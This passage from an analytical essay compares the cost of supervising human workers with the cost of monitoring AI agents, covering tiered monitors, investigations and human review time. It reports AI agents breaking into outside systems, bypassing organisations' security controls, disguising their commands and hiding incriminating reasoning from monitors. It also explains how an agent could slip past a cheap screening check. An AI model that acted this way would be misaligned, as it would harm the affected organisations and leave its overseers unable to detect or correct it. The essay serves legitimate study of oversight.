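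In their model, the lowest wage at which workers do not shirk is

wage = benefit + *c* + (*c* / *q*) × (*s* / *u* + *r*)

The benefit is what an unemployed person receives, *c* is the cost of effort to the worker, *q* is the rate at which employers catch shirkers, *s* is the rate at which people leave jobs for other reasons, *u* is the unemployment rate and *r* is the interest rate.

Suppose unemployment benefits are $12,000 a year and effort costs the worker the equivalent of $10,000 a year. Employers take a year on average to catch a shirker, 20% of workers leave each year for other reasons, and both unemployment and the interest rate are 5%. The employer must pay at least $62,500 a year to deter shirking. If supervisors caught shirkers twice as fast, $42,250 would be enough. If unemployment doubled to 10% instead, the required wage would fall almost as much, to $42,500. As unemployment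 approached zero, the required wage would rise without limit.

This is the reasoning behind counting the unemployed as guard labor. Shapiro and Stiglitz treat it as only part of the explanation for unemployment, and they expect the effect to matter most in lower-paid, lower-skilled manual jobs. Moving costs and damage to a worker's reputation also make dismissal unpleasant.

### Why private supervision wastes resources

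To the employer in the example, a dollar of wages and a dollar of monitoring are the same, since she pays both, but they differ for society. Higher pay moves money from the employer to the worker, who can spend it. Monitoring uses up a supervisor's time, which could have gone into production. Bowles and Jayadev conclude that employers use "too much stick, not enough carrot", because higher pay and less monitoring could produce the same output.

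The waste can be calculated for the example. If the employer doubled the rent from 0.6 to 1.2, she would get the same effort while spending 0.14 on monitoring instead of 0.40. The worker would gain 0.60, of which 0.26 would come from the savings on monitoring. The employer won't do this because she would have to pay the other 0.34 herself. And if every firm did it, a dismissed worker could expect a better-paid next job, so part of the extra rent would disappear.

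A new employee could in principle hand over a deposit, which economists call a performance bond, and lose it if the employer caught her shirking. Shapiro and Stiglitz object that many workers could not afford the deposit, and that an employer who keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to accuse honest workers. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether such an accusation is true.

Shapiro and Stiglitz also find that competing firms can monitor too much, at least where output rises in proportion to the number of workers. They propose a tax on monitoring, which would lead firms to monitor less and employ fewer people. The higher unemployment would then replace some of the supervision. Their model assumes that all workers are identical and indifferent to risk.

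### What cheaper monitoring did to trucking

The trip recorders that US trucking companies installed in the 1980s are a good test of the model because they made monitoring much cheaper. Bowles and Jayadev cite Baker and Hubbard's *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003) for their account of the case, but that paper is about whether companies ship goods in their own trucks or hire a carrier. The evidence on drivers who own their trucks comes from Baker and Hubbard's companion paper, *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004).

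The census survey did not record speed, so it had to be inferred from fuel use. On long hauls, recorders were associated with an extra 0.29 miles per gallon in trucks with company drivers, but only 0.13 in trucks with owner-drivers. Owners already had reason to drive economically, so their improvement presumably came from better maintenance, since recorders also help mechanics. That leaves 0.16 miles per gallon as the effect of monitoring company drivers. The estimate is shaky because few owner-drivers had recorders, and the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

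If that is right, the recorder paid for itself within a year. It cost about $500, and the better driving saved $620 a year, assuming 100,000 miles a year and fuel at $1 a gallon.

Cheaper monitoring also affected whether trucking companies used their own drivers or owner-drivers. Owner-drivers need less watching, but a company has less control over where they go. A dispatcher can send a company driver to pick up a return load, while an owner-driver can refuse the load or haggle over it. Recorders made company drivers easier to monitor, so owner-drivers lost much of their advantage but were still harder to direct.

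Between 1987 and 1992, the share of tractor-trailers driven by their owners fell from 14.6% to 10.1%. Over the same period, on-board computers, which include trip recorders and more advanced tracking systems, spread from almost no trucks to about a fifth. Baker and Hubbard attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall in driver ownership to the computers. They compared narrow segments of the industry, such as long-distance refrigerated food from California, and found that driver ownership fell most where the computers spread fastest. The link was clearest on long hauls, where drivers have more opportunity to make up time after a break.

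Companies chose where to install the computers, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. A simpler calculation that covered every segment found no clear effect. Baker and Hubbard expected that calculation to understate the effect, because nearly half of the segments had no owner-drivers to begin with, so the number there could not fall.

### When control lowers effort

In the labor discipline model, workers make an effort because they fear dismissal. Many people also do good work because they want to, and supervision can discourage them. Falk and Kosfeld tested this in a 2006 experiment. One player received money and decided how much to give to a second player, who gained twice the amount given. The second player could leave the choice free or set a small minimum. On average, the first player gave less when the second player set a minimum, which Falk and Kosfeld attributed to feeling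 mistrusted.

Later replications with other groups largely confirmed the effect, but it was usually too small to cancel the benefit of control. In one variation, it disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. An employer can probably expect some resentment of supervision, especially if the rules bind only her staff, but not enough to make supervision pointless.

Resentment makes each extra hour of supervision less effective, which lowers *b*. If *b* fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the best share of the outlay for the employer to spend on monitoring would fall from 20% to 10%.

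### An AI agent in the worker's place

Most of the model's terms change when an AI agent does the work.

| Term | Human worker | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of effort | Tiredness and boredom, which the worker bears | Computing time, which the customer pays for |
| Wage | Goes to the worker | Goes to the developer |
| Dismissal | Costs the worker her rent | Costs the developer a customer |
| Fallback | Another job or unemployment | None in the usual sense |
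| Monitoring | Discourages bad work and finds some of it | Finds bad work |

An agent with nothing to lose has an employment rent of zero, so the right side of the equation for the worker's choice is zero at any level of monitoring. Taken literally, the equation implies that supervising such an agent achieves nothing. Firms monitor agents anyway because a monitor can stop a bad action or send it to a person, and neither depends on deterring the agent.

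Spot checks are much less effective on an agent that is not deterred by the threat of dismissal. Suppose a worker could save herself $50 worth of trouble by skipping a safety test, and dismissal would cost her $20,000. Even if her employer checks only one test in a hundred, skipping it carries an expected cost of $200, so she does the test. The employer therefore gets a hundred careful tests for each one it checks. If an agent that does not respond to the threat skips a hundred tests, the same spot check catches only one, and the firm has to check every test to catch the rest.

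One advantage of spot checks on an agent is that a firm that finds a fault can often fix it in every copy of the agent by changing the instructions, whereas it would have to retrain human workers one at a time.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven AI models respond to incentives. They first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking that correctly predicted 94% of its further choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a competition. The prompt promised that if the work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome.

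Offering the model an outcome it ranked highly did not change the quality of its work. Other AI models, which weren't told which promise went with which text, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. But when the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, they preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The model could therefore do better work, and an instruction led it to do so when a reward did not. An employer whose staff responded the same way to being asked would need very few supervisors.

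However, when winning would fund something harmful, the models did worse work than when the prompt named no outcome, and judges preferred that work only 40.5% of the time. So consequences can affect a model's work, though not in a way that helps an employer. The experiment did not test rewards for the models themselves, such as wider permissions or protection from replacement, and none of the seven models was among the strongest available at the end of 2026.

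*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests pay and punishment more directly. In Mistral 7B, a small model, promises of money and threats of punishment both raised self-reported motivation before a task. But the model's performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01 with money and 4.99 with punishment. A firm that relied on these self-reports would have thought the incentives were working.

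### What can replace the rent

Developers can retrain a model that behaves badly. Unlike dismissal, retraining changes the agent directly and doesn't depend on the agent fearing it. But someone has to find the bad behavior first, so retraining depends on monitoring. The firm that uses the agent usually cannot retrain it itself.

A firm can also threaten to switch to another developer's model. The threat may mean nothing to the agent, but the developer would lose revenue. The rent therefore belongs to the developer, which has a reason to build careful agents. Shapiro and Stiglitz note that reputation works as discipline only if losing it is costly. It certainly is for a developer with many customers. But although the developer can train and test the model, it isn't present when the agent acts, so it can't decide to be more careful halfway through a task.

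Restricted permissions prevent misconduct rather than deter it. An agent that cannot send email can't leak a file by email, so nobody has to check whether it did. But the firm also loses the useful emails the agent would have sent.

Like a driver who owns the truck, a developer who paid for an agent's mistakes would have a reason to prevent them. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, includes liability among the principles he thinks new rules for agents should support. He doubts that conventional incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. Liability would also have the same problem as performance bonds, because customers could blame the agent for their own mistakes. Detailed logs would make such disputes easier to settle, but keeping them adds to the cost of oversight.

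### Does monitoring carry the whole load?

A firm that uses the agent has to rely on monitoring and restrictions for most of what the rent achieves for an employer of humans. The model does not imply that oversight must therefore take a larger share of total spending. Suppose the agent costs 1, paying more has no effect, and the amount of acceptable work is *m*^*b*, with *b* still 0.2. The firm's best spending on monitoring is then 0.25 out of a total of 1.25, which is 20%, the same share as before.

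The share depends on *b*, which for an AI agent depends on how often the agent goes wrong, how much damage it does and how much of that damage the monitor prevents. Suppose an agent costs $1 a run and two runs in a hundred go wrong. If each bad run does $1 of damage, even a perfect monitor is worth no more than $2 per hundred runs, an overhead of 2%. If each does $10 of damage, the limit is 20%, and at $100 it is 200%. An employer could therefore have reason to spend almost nothing on monitoring an agent that drafts internal memos, but more than the cost of the work itself if the same agent has access to customers' accounts.

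## What machine monitoring of AI agents costs

The damage an agent could do limits how much it is worth spending to monitor it, but doesn't determine what monitoring costs. Published figures for the running cost range from about 1% to about 20% of the computing being checked. Investigations and pauses are extra, and can easily cost more than running the monitor.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new monitoring system and put its cost at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference compute is the computing power a model uses to produce output. For every $100 of computing that the monitored agents use, OpenAI therefore spends about another $20 on monitoring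 them. This is an overhead of about 20%, and monitoring's share of the combined spending is about 17%.

The 20% applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors, which is much less than everything its computers do. The company requires the new monitoring when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After deciding on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to all other use of Astra with tools.

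Even within a training run, the percentage applies only to inference. In reinforcement learning, that includes the model's attempts at its tasks but not the updates made to the model afterward. If attempts took up 70% of a run's computing (an illustrative figure), a 20% overhead on them would add 14% to the cost of the run. OpenAI warns that the overhead varies a lot between kinds of training and evaluation.

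The 20% figure also excludes the time staff spend responding to alarms and the cost of any pause that follows. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

According to OpenAI's November report on research acceleration, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices. Monitoring all of that at a 20% overhead would cost $480 a day, or $120,000 over 250 working days. This is an illustration, and OpenAI has not reported such a sum. List prices include a margin, so if computing accounts for half of the price, the monitoring would cost $240 a day. The cost could also be lower if some of the researcher's use involves older models or no tools.

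*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the new system. That promise was fairly easy to make in August, because most of the monitored work was OpenAI's own research. Astra went on sale on September 3, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company now also monitors all customer use of Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost". The overview gives no percentage.

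A firm that uses Astra may therefore benefit from monitoring whose cost does not appear in its accounts. If OpenAI later raises its prices to recover that cost, adding 20% to the new prices for monitoring would count the cost twice.

### Why a cheap first check saves so much

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, whose cost fell from 23% to about 1%, are AI models that check another model's output for violations of Anthropic's usage rules. They guard against people who misuse the model, for instance to get dangerous information. They are not built to catch an agent that departs from its instructions, which is the job of OpenAI's monitors, so the 1% figure is not an estimate of what that job costs. But Anthropic's way of reducing the cost applies to both jobs. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, a lightweight check now runs on all traffic, and the expensive analysis runs only on the small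 part that the check flags.

The arithmetic is simple. If screening a run costs a fraction *s* of the run itself, the screen flags a fraction *p* of runs, and reviewing a flagged run costs a fraction *r*, then

overhead = *s* + *p* × *r*

Suppose screening a run costs 1% as much as the run itself, and having another AI model review it costs 50%. If the screen sends 5% of runs to the reviewer, the overhead is 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.50, or 3.5%. Having the reviewer read every run would cost 50%.

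| Arrangement | Screening | Review | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every run | none | 50% | 50% |
| Screen every run, review 5% | 1% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Screen every run, review 20% | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| Screen every run, review 5% with a reviewer that costs four times as much as the run | 1% | 20% | 21% |

A middle tier can reduce the cost further. If a reviewer that costs 10% of a run checks the 5% of runs that are flagged and passes a fifth of them to the 50% reviewer, the overhead falls to 2%. Half of that is the cost of screening every run, so more tiers would save little. A firm would need a cheaper screen to get the overhead well below 1%.

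By the same formula, Anthropic's expensive analysis can examine no more than about 4% of traffic at an overhead of 1%, even if the first check is free. This assumes that the analysis still adds 23% to the cost of the traffic it examines.

OpenAI's system also has tiers. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word), then suspicious cases go to automated investigators that use more and more computing. Since both companies use tiers, that choice doesn't explain the gap between Anthropic's 1% and OpenAI's 20%. A tiered system could end up near 20% in the way shown in the last row of the table, or because the screen flags a fifth of runs and each review costs about as much as the run. OpenAI's post does not break the figure down.

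The most likely explanation is that judging an agent's conduct takes more reading. A misuse classifier can often detect forbidden content from a few paragraphs of output, but whether an agent was allowed to delete a folder depends on what the user asked for, what the agent had learned by then and what it did next. OpenAI's investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. The screen may also flag more runs in training and testing, where models attempt hard tasks under pressure to score well, than it would among ordinary customers. If so, monitoring customers' use of Astra should cost less than 20%, though OpenAI's word "significant" suggests well over 1%.

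### Will the overhead fall?

The cost of monitoring could fall a lot, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers. OpenAI calls its figure a current estimate, and its system was only weeks old at the time. After a serious incident, engineers usually get a system working before they try to make it cheaper.

Other pressures could make monitoring more expensive. Google DeepMind has published a plan for monitoring its internal agents and expects to need "increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them", according to Srikumar and Nguyen. Stronger agents do longer and more complicated work, which a weak monitor may not be able to assess reliably. If the monitor has to be about as capable as the agent, the cost of each review rises along with the cost of the agent's runs.

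That would at least keep the ratio steady. Cheaper computing would also keep it steady, because machine monitoring, unlike human review, runs on the same chips as the work it monitors. If the price of computing halves, a run that cost $1.00 costs $0.50, its monitoring falls from $0.20 to $0.10, and the overhead is still 20%. The overhead falls only if the monitor becomes cheaper relative to the agent or the screen flags fewer runs.

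When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. In the example above, halving the flags would lower the overhead only from 3.5% to 2.25%, because the screening still costs 1%. Part of the drop in flags may also come from Astra being harder to monitor, since OpenAI found that it is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which is one of the things the monitors read. I expect this to be the smaller part, because OpenAI's other tests do point to better behavior.

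Building the tiers also takes engineers, and Srikumar and Nguyen say most firms have not made the investment. Whether it pays off depends on scale. A team that costs $2 million a year and cuts the overhead from 23% to 1% saves 22 cents on every dollar of inference, so the firm breaks even at about $9 million of inference a year. A developer such as Anthropic spends well above that. A regional bank with a few dozen agents may never reach it, and would do better to buy monitoring from a vendor with many customers.

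Smaller firms can save money more crudely by monitoring some agents closely and others hardly at all. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend this, and contrast an agent that summarizes meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. If the loan agent accounts for a tenth of a bank's AI spending, a monitor that raises that agent's cost by 50% raises the total by only 5%. They also point to network security, where firms long ago gave up on recording everything and log perhaps one packet of data in a thousand.

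Selective monitoring works only if the firm knows where the danger is. OpenAI used to concentrate its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work because it combined strong abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. That judgment was sensible, but the attack on Hugging Face grew out of an evaluation. The new rules cover every evaluation that gives tools to models at Sol's level or above.

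### What the cheap check gives up

If the initial screen misses a bad run, the expensive reviewer never sees it. To estimate the loss, suppose that 10,000 runs cost $1 each, 100 of them are bad, and the screen and the reviewer each catch 90% of the bad runs they check.

| Arrangement | Cost | Bad runs caught | Cost per bad run caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen every run, review the flagged 5% | $350 | 81 | $4.32 |
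| Review every run | $5,000 | 90 | $55.56 |

The screen flags 500 runs, of which 90 are bad, and the reviewer confirms 81 of those. Full review catches nine more for another $4,650, or about $517 each. A firm should pay that only if a bad run would do more than $517 of damage.

The nine is an estimate that assumes the reviewer is as likely to miss an obvious case as a subtle one. In practice the two monitors will probably have trouble with the same runs. If the reviewer would also have missed all ten bad runs that escape the screen, the tiers lose nothing. But an agent that behaves badly only in ways the cheap check can't detect would get past it every time, however strong the reviewer behind it.

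A firm can estimate how many bad runs its screen misses by having the reviewer check a random sample of the runs that passed. The sample is cheap, but it reveals little because missed bad runs are rare. In the example, 9,500 runs pass the screen and ten of them are bad. Reviewing 1% of the 9,500 costs about $48 and would find an average of 0.09 bad runs. The firm would need about eleven batches, or 110,000 runs, to expect to find one bad run, and several times as many to estimate the miss rate with any confidence.

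Firms can also plant bad runs and count how many the screen catches, or pay outsiders to try to get past it. METR has run tests of the second kind for both leading developers. One of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and in the autumn a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's. Both tests found new weaknesses, which presumably cost more to fix than to find. The tests took three person-weeks of labor for Anthropic and six for OpenAI, a tiny expense compared with the computing that such monitors use.

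False alarms are the other kind of error, and they are more disruptive when the monitor can stop an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action and can then continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

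Stopping a long task wastes the computing already done on it. If each task costs $40 and false alarms stop one in a hundred at a random point, the customer loses an average of $20 per false alarm, which adds 20 cents, or 0.5%, to the average cost of a task. This is small as long as false alarms stay rare, and it does not include the customer's wait for the result.

### What it costs to investigate

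After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders examine what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days and used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which pay for running a developer's models. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR took no payment.

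The money went on reading more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by about 1,200 agents, along with some 1,300 extremely long transcripts. The researchers had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The credits come to about $300 per transcript, although some of the money paid for experiments and for sorting the messages.

Three people for six days is 18 working days, so the credits come to about $22,000 per person per day, roughly nine times what the median OpenAI researcher used. The researchers may have done some of the work between visits, which would lower the daily figure. Their pay must still have been a small part of the cost. At an assumed $2,000 a day each, it would be $36,000.

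METR's investigation also grew from a planned two days at OpenAI to six. METR returned for two days to ask how the company had put the data together and to run further experiments, then for two more because OpenAI had assembled a more complete set of transcripts. Agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, all on a small scale. Such disguises lengthen a review because investigators cannot take the record at face value.

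The $400,000 inquiry was narrow. It concentrated on a single week in July and excluded earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI ran a separate investigation at its own expense.

OpenAI's search through its older records is far larger. According to company figures quoted by Zahn in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, the search covers about 50 petabytes of logs and uses roughly 7,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI models), "at a cost of over half a million dollars a day". That cost covers only the chips and works out to about $3 per chip per hour. OpenAI estimates that a person would need around 66 million years to read as much plain text.

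At that rate, a month of searching costs more than $15 million, nearly 40 times what METR used, but only about 30 cents per gigabyte of the archive. A gigabyte of plain text would fill about 2,000 books, so even a year-long search could give nearly all of the records only a very superficial look. As in its monitoring, OpenAI starts with a broad search, narrows the results through three rounds of AI review, and has human investigators examine what is left. Reading the archive as carefully as METR read its transcripts would cost about $3 million for every 10,000 transcripts, and OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for the July experiments alone.

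By late September the company had notified more than 100 organizations that its agents had bypassed their security controls or affected their services. It had found no other compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face. That finding is useful, but its monetary value is hard to estimate, and the search would have cost the same if it had found something worse.

Some spending after an incident counts as residual loss rather than oversight. OpenAI, for example, is offering Australia credits from a $1 billion fund after its agents got into the websites of four government bodies there. The credits compensate for harm that the checks did not prevent.

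In computing alone, monitoring built before a breach can cost more than monitoring built afterward. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that building it afterward always costs more, and OpenAI's search, at half a million dollars a day, seems to support them. But a company that spends $1 million a day on inference would pay $73 million a year for monitoring at a 20% overhead. A search like OpenAI's would cost it $45 million if it lasted 90 days, and it might not need one every year. The case for monitoring in advance therefore has to rest on the harm it prevents. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed the Australian sites without authorization. The company found this in mid-August and told the agencies in September, when it was too late for anyone to stop it.

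Developers don't pay for all of this oversight. METR, a nonprofit, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026 for work that includes evaluating monitoring systems and investigating incidents. Much of the money will go to research on what AI can do, so only part of it counts as oversight, but an estimate based on AI companies' accounts would miss that part.

### Work that stopped

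The largest burden of checking may be delayed work, which nobody bills for. Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was part of the same response. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, and on September 1 OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

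OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a sum. Since the chips did other work in the meantime, the main loss is time. A new model might earn $50 million a week more than the one it replaces, until its own successor comes out. If it is released two weeks late and the successor arrives on schedule, the developer loses $100 million in revenue. OpenAI's log search would have to run for 200 days to cost that much, so for a company that sells a product with a short life, a short delay can cost more than a lot of monitoring. The $50 million is invented, but the comparison does not depend much on the exact figure.

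It is harder to say how much of such a delay is due to oversight. OpenAI gives two reasons for the extra safeguards on Astra. Criminals might use the model to attack well-protected systems, and the model might take harmful actions on its own. Only the first reason would remain if Astra were perfectly trustworthy. The pause in training was mostly about the model's own actions, since outsiders could not use an unreleased model. The release delay was about both risks, and there is no good way to divide it between them.

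During the pause, OpenAI built stronger isolation around programs that run code written by models, separated risky work from the internet and removed shared services that agents might exploit. Later models will use the same defenses, so part of the expense is an investment, and attributing all of it to the summer of 2026 would overstate that summer's costs. But the expense has not ended. In August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research first, so other research waited longer.

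Constantin reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down in August. But in October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension itself costs nothing and probably saves a little computing.

Anthropic loses information when it tests agents without web access. Many of the jobs that customers give an agent involve the web, so the evaluation has to leave those jobs out or use a copy of the web, which takes engineers work to build and is never quite like the real thing. A developer that tests its agents under less realistic conditions knows less about how they will behave for customers, and may have to monitor them more closely after release. In that case, a restriction that looks free during testing would raise the running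 cost of monitoring later.

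## How much time people spend checking AI work

A company can see the cost of machine monitoring on its computing bill, but people check AI work a few minutes at a time, and few firms record those minutes. Most published figures are workers' own estimates. A few come from screen recordings, logs and timed experiments, which are more reliable but cover narrower kinds of work.

### The 6.4 hours

The most detailed survey estimate of the time workers spend checking AI work is 6.4 hours a week, from *The Work AI Index 2026*. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer, in December 2025 and January 2026. Half were in the United States, a quarter in Britain and a quarter in Australia.

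Several of the researchers work at universities, but the institute that ran the survey belongs to Glean, which sells workplace AI. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) advertises a product that connects AI to a company's own data. The survey's largest category of hidden work is giving AI the context it lacks, which Glean's product is meant to supply. Glean therefore benefits from a large figure, though that doesn't make the figure wrong.

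The 6.4 hours cover what the survey calls "botsitting", meaning all the work of making AI usable. Only some of it is checking.

| Activity | Hours a week | Is it checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI context | 2.3 | No |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 | Yes |
| Debugging | 1.7 | Mostly |
| Cleaning up, switching tools and other work | 0.2 | Partly |

Respondents spent between 2.2 and 4.1 hours a week checking and correcting AI work, or 13% to 24% of the roughly 17 hours a week they spent on AI. This excludes the time they spent giving the AI context, because even a perfectly reliable assistant would need to be told which version of the budget is final, as a new employee would. The split between context and correction is rough, since a worker who rewrites a prompt may be adding context and fixing an error at once.

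Workers in the survey also said that AI saves them about 11 hours a week. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* says that more than half of this "comes back in another form". That is true only if workers left out botsitting when they estimated their savings. If someone reported saving two hours because they finished and checked a report two hours early, they had already subtracted the checking time.

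The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) avoids this problem because the Bureau asked how many more hours people would have needed without AI. Of those who had used AI at work in the past week, a quarter said less than one hour and another 31% said one to two, so most saved two hours or less. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans toward senior staff, technology companies and people who use AI a lot, so their 6.4 hours probably describe a fairly heavy user's week.

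Surveys by two other software companies produced figures close to Glean's. Workday surveyed 3,200 business leaders, and The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* reports that 85% of employees save one to seven hours a week but lose nearly 40% of that time to rework. For someone who saves seven hours, the loss is a little under three. Zapier surveyed more than 1,100 people who use AI at US companies, and Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) reports that 58% of them spend at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output, and 35% spend five or more. All three surveys rely on people's estimates and could share the same errors.

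The surveys also measure how much checking people do, which may be less than their employers want. In the Work AI Index, 39% of respondents said they sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they have not fully checked.

### Recordings and timed work

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly allowed or forbade AI on real programming tasks. METR labeled screen recordings of 44 tasks where AI was allowed and found that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote.

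Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalyzed METR's data on 246 tasks and found that AI slowed the developers down overall by 19% or 24%, depending on how one defines the average. At 19%, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work would account for about 11 of the extra 19 minutes. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they presumably lost some of the other eight minutes asking for code that they then threw away. Today's agents make fewer mistakes but write much larger changes, so the share of time spent on review and cleanup may now be higher or lower than 9%.

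Lijo also examined GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, in the version where an expert reviews every output. Review time alone limits the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times, so reviewing takes about 28% as long as doing the task by hand. A faster or more accurate model would not raise this limit if the expert still reviewed everything in the same way.

People check much less when they have little reason to be careful. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) measured how long job applicants spent editing cover letters that an AI tool had drafted. Among the weaker writers, 68% averaged less than a minute per letter, as did 51% of the stronger writers, who were presumably better at finding faults.

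### Code review

Programmers leave unusually good records of checking. They usually propose changes to shared code through pull requests, which others can discuss before accepting. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests from AI agents with those from people in the same projects. People took part in 42% of the reviews of agents' work and 47% of the reviews of human work. Reviews by people alone made up 8% of the reviews of agents' work and 25% of the reviews of human work. Other AI tools did much of the reviewing in both groups.

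About 26% of people's comments on agents' requests were commands to an agent, compared with 2% of their comments on human requests. Reviewers presumably used many of those commands to have the agent fix problems they had found, so they may spend less time on corrections than the number of comments suggests. People can also read a change without commenting, and the logs don't record that time.

AI-written code seems to need somewhat more discussion. Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' requests were accepted sooner than people's, and suggests that agents may get smaller, better-defined jobs. Results varied by agent, and requests from Devin drew noticeably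 more comments than people's.

If agents triple a team's output and review time rises in proportion to the number of review rounds, reviewers have about 3.4 times as much work. They could easily absorb the extra tenth per change if the number of changes stayed the same. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. About half had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

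*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. By the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code. On average, developers reported spending less time on every one of six development tasks except reviewing.

### What reviewers miss

Time spent checking is a cost whether or not the check works. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington (2026), reports three studies of how well people find an agent's errors, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and runs code. Participants could read its plan, a description of every action and summaries of groups of actions, and could look at screenshots or watch the browser live.

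In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

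Some participants trusted the agent's own account of its work. One read in the log that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, but the cart contained two. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants complained that the full record was long and repetitive, especially when they returned to a task after doing something else.

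The second study therefore tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a written explanation linked to screenshots, they recognized 52%. With a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and a list of the agent's assumptions, they recognized 65%, but took nearly nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for the other summaries. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The flowchart may have done worst because it draws attention to the agent's steps, and participants who accepted wrong answers often said those steps looked reasonable.

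For the last study, the researchers linked the checklist and assumptions to the agent's full record and compared this new interface with the original. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Accuracy rose only from 73% (35 of 48 judgments) to 77% (37 of 48). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the whole gain came from accepting two more right answers with the new one.

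The new interface helped people find errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. It also made participants who accepted a wrong answer more confident in it, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the original interface. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few participants.

These results suggest that people spend a lot of time checking for each error they catch. Participants spent almost four minutes on each answer and missed nearly half of the errors. If one answer in ten were wrong and people still caught 54% of the errors, they would have to check 18 or 19 answers to catch one error, which would take about 70 minutes. Catching an error could take longer at work, because people probably pay less attention when errors are rare. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, and several said they would not make that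 effort in everyday life.

### When delegation pays

Whether so much checking is worthwhile depends on what the work would cost without AI. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give the expected cost of delegating a task and checking the result:

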